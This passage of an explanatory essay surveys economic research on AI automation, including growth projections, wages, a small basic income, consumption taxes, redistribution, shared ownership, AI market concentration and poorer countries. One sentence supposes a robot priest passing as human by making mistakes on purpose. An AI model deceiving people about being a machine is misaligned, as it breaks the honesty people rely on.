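Korinek's explosion results rely on the case in the last row. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes even perfect automation of cognitive work worth less than a fifth of GDP. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth speeds up much.

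Jones and Tonetti then project growth in a model where automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have since 1950, by about 3.6 percentage points a year, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Full automation therefore leads to an explosion in this model too, but more slowly than in Korinek's simulation.

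Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are less reliable than their logic. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks machines had taken over. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the 3.6-point gap in private business shrinks to 0.1 points.

The fast case may also be too slow. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Progress in AI lends this some support, since the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. But a nurse's or an electrician's tasks won't necessarily become easier to automate at that speed, and if links are weak, those are the tasks that would limit growth.

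### Evidence so far

Davidson and colleagues report that AI labs increasingly use AI to speed up their own work, so the loop in AI research has started. It is still some way from the full automation in their six-year simulation. Jones wrote in 2026 that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If he is right, those decisions are the weak links in AI research.

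Past progress partly supports both sides of the argument about compute. Better algorithms have steadily reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance, which makes a software-driven loop more plausible. But labs have also invested heavily in chips because more training compute has predictably improved capability, as Davidson and colleagues explain. Automated researchers would probably still compete for those chips.

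Korinek told Cole that AI doesn't yet show up in the statistics on growth, productivity or unemployment, even though investment in AI had grown by a factor of 2.5 in each of the past two years. If that investment does lift GDP, the rise won't show that AI makes people more productive, because building data centers adds to GDP either way. Two studies that Phillips and Korinek list as further reading suggest small gains for firms. One found that adopting AI raised labor productivity in the EU by 4 percent on average. In the other, a survey of more than 5,000 executives, firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years. Korinek has also pointed out that GDP misses much of the value people get from cheap or free digital services, so the statistics could understate AI's effects.

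Ordinary growth today is weak evidence against an explosion later. In Jones and Tonetti's historical case, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. Their computer-industry case is easier to check because growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030.

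## Policy: human-only jobs, slower automation, basic income and competition

If wages fall as they do in Korinek's models, a government can support people by keeping labor scarce, so that work still pays, or by sharing out income that doesn't come from work. Korinek has analyzed both, but most of his recommendations are about sharing income.

The earlier worked example, with ten units of capital and one of labor, shows why. Full automation gives an output of 11, of which workers get 1 and owners of capital get 10. Suppose the government bans machines from a fifth of all tasks. Output falls to 9.6, but workers now get 3.7 and owners get 5.9. If the government instead allows full automation and taxes owners to bring workers up to the same 3.7, owners keep 7.3. The tax therefore costs owners less than the ban and gives workers just as much, provided it doesn't discourage investment and workers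 can count on getting the money.

### Human-only jobs

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2023), Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people might want humans to do even if machines could do it equally well. Their examples include priests, judges and lawmakers. In Korinek and Suh's model, enough of these jobs would keep labor scarce and wages growing after full automation becomes possible. In the worked example, society would have to reserve more than one-eleventh of all tasks for people, or the wage would still collapse.

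Korinek adds other candidates for human-only jobs in his 2024 policy paper. Some parents will want a human to look after their children, and some patients will want a therapist who has felt emotional pain. Soccer fans may not care how well a robot plays. People may also have to keep judging whether AI systems act in line with human values. He expects these jobs to last longer than ones that survive because customers don't yet trust machines or because the law requires a licensed professional. A doctor or lawyer in the second group could become a "human veneer" who passes on an AI system's advice.

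Even so, he thinks many human-only jobs will erode. If AI judges proved fairer and more consistent, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to human ones. A robot priest might understand people so well that nobody could tell it was a robot, especially if it made a few mistakes on purpose. Even if the law required robots to identify themselves, people could still prefer them. Customers would also struggle to pay for human services if most of them had lost their own wages.

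Korinek doesn't propose reserving large parts of the economy for people. He and Juelfs would support jobs during the transition for those who want them, but he told the Center for AI Policy in a December 2024 interview that he wouldn't want his children to do work that AI can do much better.

### Slowing automation

Korinek and Suh also work out what a government would do if it wanted wages to grow as fast as possible. In the scenario where AGI arrives in 20 years, it would not restrict automation until about year 14. After that, it would limit automation to 9 percent of the remaining human-only tasks a year, the pace at which wages grow fastest. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing.

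Slowing automation reduces output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually forgoes almost all of the output it could have produced. By then, without the slowdown, a government could tax a small part of the extra output and pay workers more than the wages the policy protects. Korinek and Suh use the slowdown to illustrate this trade-off and don't recommend it. A real government would also have to recognize the turning point in time and stop companies from automating abroad. The model leaves out automation abroad because it has only one economy.

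Korinek prefers a milder approach, which he developed with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Governments would steer innovation towards technologies that make workers more productive, for example by taxing robots that replace them. But *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) explains that this stops working once labor has lost most of its value. Steering innovation can therefore help prepare for the transition, but it can't replace sharing income later.

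### A basic income that starts small

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment that everyone gets, whether or not they work. Korinek and Juelfs recommend introducing a small UBI now and having it rise automatically if labor's share of income falls. They also want to separate social insurance from work, since people often need a work history to qualify for retirement or unemployment benefits.

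Korinek opposes a large universal basic income for now. Existing programs direct more of their money to people who need it, so replacing them with equal payments would hurt the poorest. The economy also still needs people to work. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, which was almost all of the federal government's revenue when he and Juelfs made the comparison in 2022.

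These objections get weaker if most people lose their wages. Targeting saves less money when nearly everyone needs help, and there is less reason to worry about people leaving jobs that machines could do. In the interview, Korinek therefore argued for a "seed UBI" of perhaps a few dollars a month, so that a working system would be ready. He pointed to the US government's rushed Covid relief, which sent checks to dead people and set unemployment benefits regardless of recipients' previous earnings. He said passing a law would take at least several months, and building the program into an existing agency probably another year.

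It is less clear how the seed payment would grow. Korinek and Juelfs suggest tying it to the part of national income that doesn't go to labor. In the most extreme of the 2026 scenarios, that part is about 81 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, so a payment of $5 a month would rise to about $9, while reaching $1,000 would take a 200-fold increase. A seed UBI could therefore solve the administrative problem, but legislators would still have to vote for a much larger payment or for a formula that raises it much faster.

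### Incentives and the value of work

A common objection to a UBI is that people would stop working. Korinek and Juelfs reply that if someone quits because they no longer need the money, the job wasn't worth it to them at that wage. Their leaving also makes labor scarcer, which raises pay for those who stay. The real harm to incentives comes from the taxes that fund the payments. This reply is weaker today than it would be in a highly automated economy, because other people still depend on the work that someone might give up.

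Work also gives people structure, friends and a sense of purpose. Korinek and Juelfs include these benefits in their model and find that some people should keep working even if they produce nothing of economic value, because they enjoy it so much. But they would subsidize work only if it benefits others or if people underestimate how much they would miss working. They also note that 65 percent of American workers told Gallup they weren't engaged in their jobs. Those workers might not be happier without a job, though, since even a dull one can provide routine and company.

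Korinek hopes that a world with less work would feel like retirement. He told the Center for AI Policy that people on average become happier when they retire, whereas unemployment makes people miserable, partly because everyone around them has a job. But a 25-year-old who never finds a job can't look back on decades of work as retirees can. He and Juelfs accept that it may take a new generation to get used to life without work.

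The case for a UBI also depends on a moral view. The finance scholar Ben Charoenwong, in *Discussion of “Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work”*, points out that the original paper's prescriptions are utilitarian: they aim for the greatest total well-being. Someone who thinks people should earn their income could accept all of the economics and still object to a UBI.

### Taxes when wages shrink

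Governments in rich countries raise much of their money by taxing wages, so they could lose revenue just as more people need support. Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes. A permanent 25 percent tax on spending reduces the purchasing power of both wages and existing wealth by a fifth, because $125 buys $100 worth of goods. It doesn't penalize saving, since people pay the same rate whenever they spend.

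Such a tax can redistribute a lot of money if everyone receives an equal share of the revenue. If average spending before tax is $50,000 per person, each person receives $12,500, or a little over $1,000 a month. Someone who spends $20,000 pays $5,000 in tax and gains $7,500 overall, while someone who spends $200,000 pays $50,000 and loses $37,500 overall.

Taxes on AI services can work in the same way if only final consumers pay them. Examples include taxes on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and on robot services in the home. Taxing compute or robots themselves would discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave those taxes for later. Leaving compute untaxed would benefit AI companies, including Anthropic, which Korinek was advising at the time, but advice against taxing ordinary returns on investment is standard in tax theory.

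They would also tax rents, which are returns above the minimum needed to make an investment worthwhile. Land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopolies can all produce rents, and taxing those rents doesn't discourage investment. But tax authorities struggle to tell a rent from a reward for taking a large risk.

Korinek and Lockwood's most speculative proposal applies to an economy where autonomous AI systems use much of the output for purposes other than human consumption. Consumption taxes would miss that output, so governments would have to tax the systems' capital directly. They compare setting this tax to deciding how much of a growing resource to harvest, since whatever people take now can't grow further. In their simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent.

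### How much redistribution would AI require?

Tabarrok argues that the bill could be surprisingly small, because workers can receive a smaller share of a much larger economy without losing income. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), he assumes that without AI the economy would grow by 2 percent a year per person and labor would receive 60 percent of GDP. If AI makes GDP g times as large as it would otherwise have been, keeping workers as a group whole requires a transfer of

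60/g − labor's new share (both in percent of GDP)

If the result is negative, workers need no transfer. He applies this to three views of the next ten years.

| | Annual growth per person | Labor share after ten years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces little work and adds little growth | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labor income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

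The same formula gives a larger transfer if wages disappear completely. After ten years of 10 percent growth, it would be 28 percent of GDP. With 18 percent growth, as in the later years of Korinek and Suh's AGI simulations, it would be 14 percent. So fast growth makes compensation much easier, but the transfer is still large if labor earns almost nothing.

Tabarrok's totals also don't show differences among workers. In the extreme 2026 scenario, total labor income holds steady, but replacing the income lost by workers in cognitive occupations would cost about 9 percent of GDP. Korinek and his coauthors say compensation for technological change has never been that large. Tabarrok replies that fewer young people will become accountants as older ones retire, so fewer workers will have to switch careers. He also points to US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020,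 and to Britain's one-time payment to slaveowners after abolition, which cost about 5 percent. These examples show that governments can spend large sums, but both are well below 9 percent.

He would provide some of the support by replacing taxes on labor with taxes on consumption. If workers receive 45 percent of income, and so do about 45 percent of the spending, each dollar of tax shifted this way leaves them 55 cents better off. Shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would give them 2.75 percent of GDP. But this does little for people who have lost their wages, and Tabarrok agrees that they would still need payments.

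He and Korinek roughly agree on the arithmetic. Korinek wrote in 2024 that a "small sliver" of AGI's fast-growing output could compensate workers. But someone still has to make that transfer happen, and Korinek and Stiglitz had already warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that economists make things too easy for themselves if they show only that everyone *could* gain.

### Political power and ownership

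People who live on a basic income can't go on strike. If a few companies or investors receive most of the income, they may gain enough political influence to keep the payments low. In his 2024 paper, Korinek recognizes that concentrated economic power could undermine democratic institutions. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed such political and economic dangers.

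Shared ownership is a partial answer. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could buy stakes in AI companies through sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). "Universal basic capital" would give people their own shares. "Windfall clauses" are voluntary promises by companies to share exceptionally large profits. Public and private shareholdings work like insurance because they pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it transforms the economy, which is when wages and the taxes on them would be falling. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to prepare these measures before that happens.

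Shares that individuals own are harder for a later government to take away than an annual payment, but the owners might sell them. Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow indefinitely, with the descendants of the most patient and skilled AI investors owning more and more. If they are right, giving everyone an equal stake once wouldn't prevent this, and neither would keeping workers' incomes at the level they would have had without AI, as in Tabarrok's calculation.

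### Competition among AI companies

How widely the gains spread also depends on how many companies sell advanced AI. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving another customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion, a company with ten million customers must recover $100 from each, but one with 200 million needs only $5. These economies of scale favor large companies and could create a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Korinek and Vipra warned in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (April 2024) that the market for the most capable models would tend toward concentration.

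Korinek and Vipra revised *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) as the market changed. In their first draft, from September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, they report, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only about 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding, and Meta gave away its Llama models. OpenAI cut its price per unit of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months.

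This competition may not last. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Companies that can't recover their training costs may eventually have to leave the market or merge. Korinek and Vipra also worry about tipping, in which one company pulls so far ahead that rivals can't catch up. The first lab to automate its own research might gain such a lead.

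Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, could also shut out rivals. A cloud provider that owns an AI lab could give that lab better access to chips, and a company with a popular phone or search engine could make its own model the default. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's study, says AI companies will have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products.

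So far, no single company dominates the market. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer leading models, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. But the leading labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their advantage may be larger than it looks from their public models.

Korinek wants governments to act before one company dominates. His 2024 paper suggests that regulators might require companies to share data or make their systems work together, and that they should keep compute widely available. Shared data would help new companies train models, and compatible systems would let customers switch more easily. These are options rather than detailed proposals. But companies may invest less if they have to share what they build, and Korinek and Vipra warn that freely available models could become a safety risk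 as they grow more capable.

Competition among companies doesn't protect wages. Korinek told the Center for AI Policy that companies in competitive industries will replace workers sooner. Cheaper AI helps consumers, but it makes human work less competitive and leaves smaller monopoly profits to tax. Antitrust policy can spread the gains through lower prices and limit the power of any one company, but people without wages would still need another source of income.

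### Countries without AI companies

Redistribution is harder between countries. Many poorer countries rely on exporting labor-intensive goods and services. In the Philippines, about 1.7 million people work in outsourced business services such as call centers, an industry that brings in about 8 percent of GDP, according to the Center for AI Policy's interviewer. If companies abroad replace these workers with AI, the Philippines loses wages and tax revenue, while much of the profit goes to countries with AI companies.

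A country in this position could tax the AI services its residents buy, but that would mostly raise prices for them and wouldn't reach profits earned elsewhere. Korinek notes in his 2024 paper that no established global institution can redistribute income on the necessary scale. He and Juelfs calculated that giving everyone on Earth even $100 a year would cost $790 billion, about as much as the world's ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. They hope that countries and companies that profit from AI will share some of the gains through aid and philanthropy, though neither would be required to.
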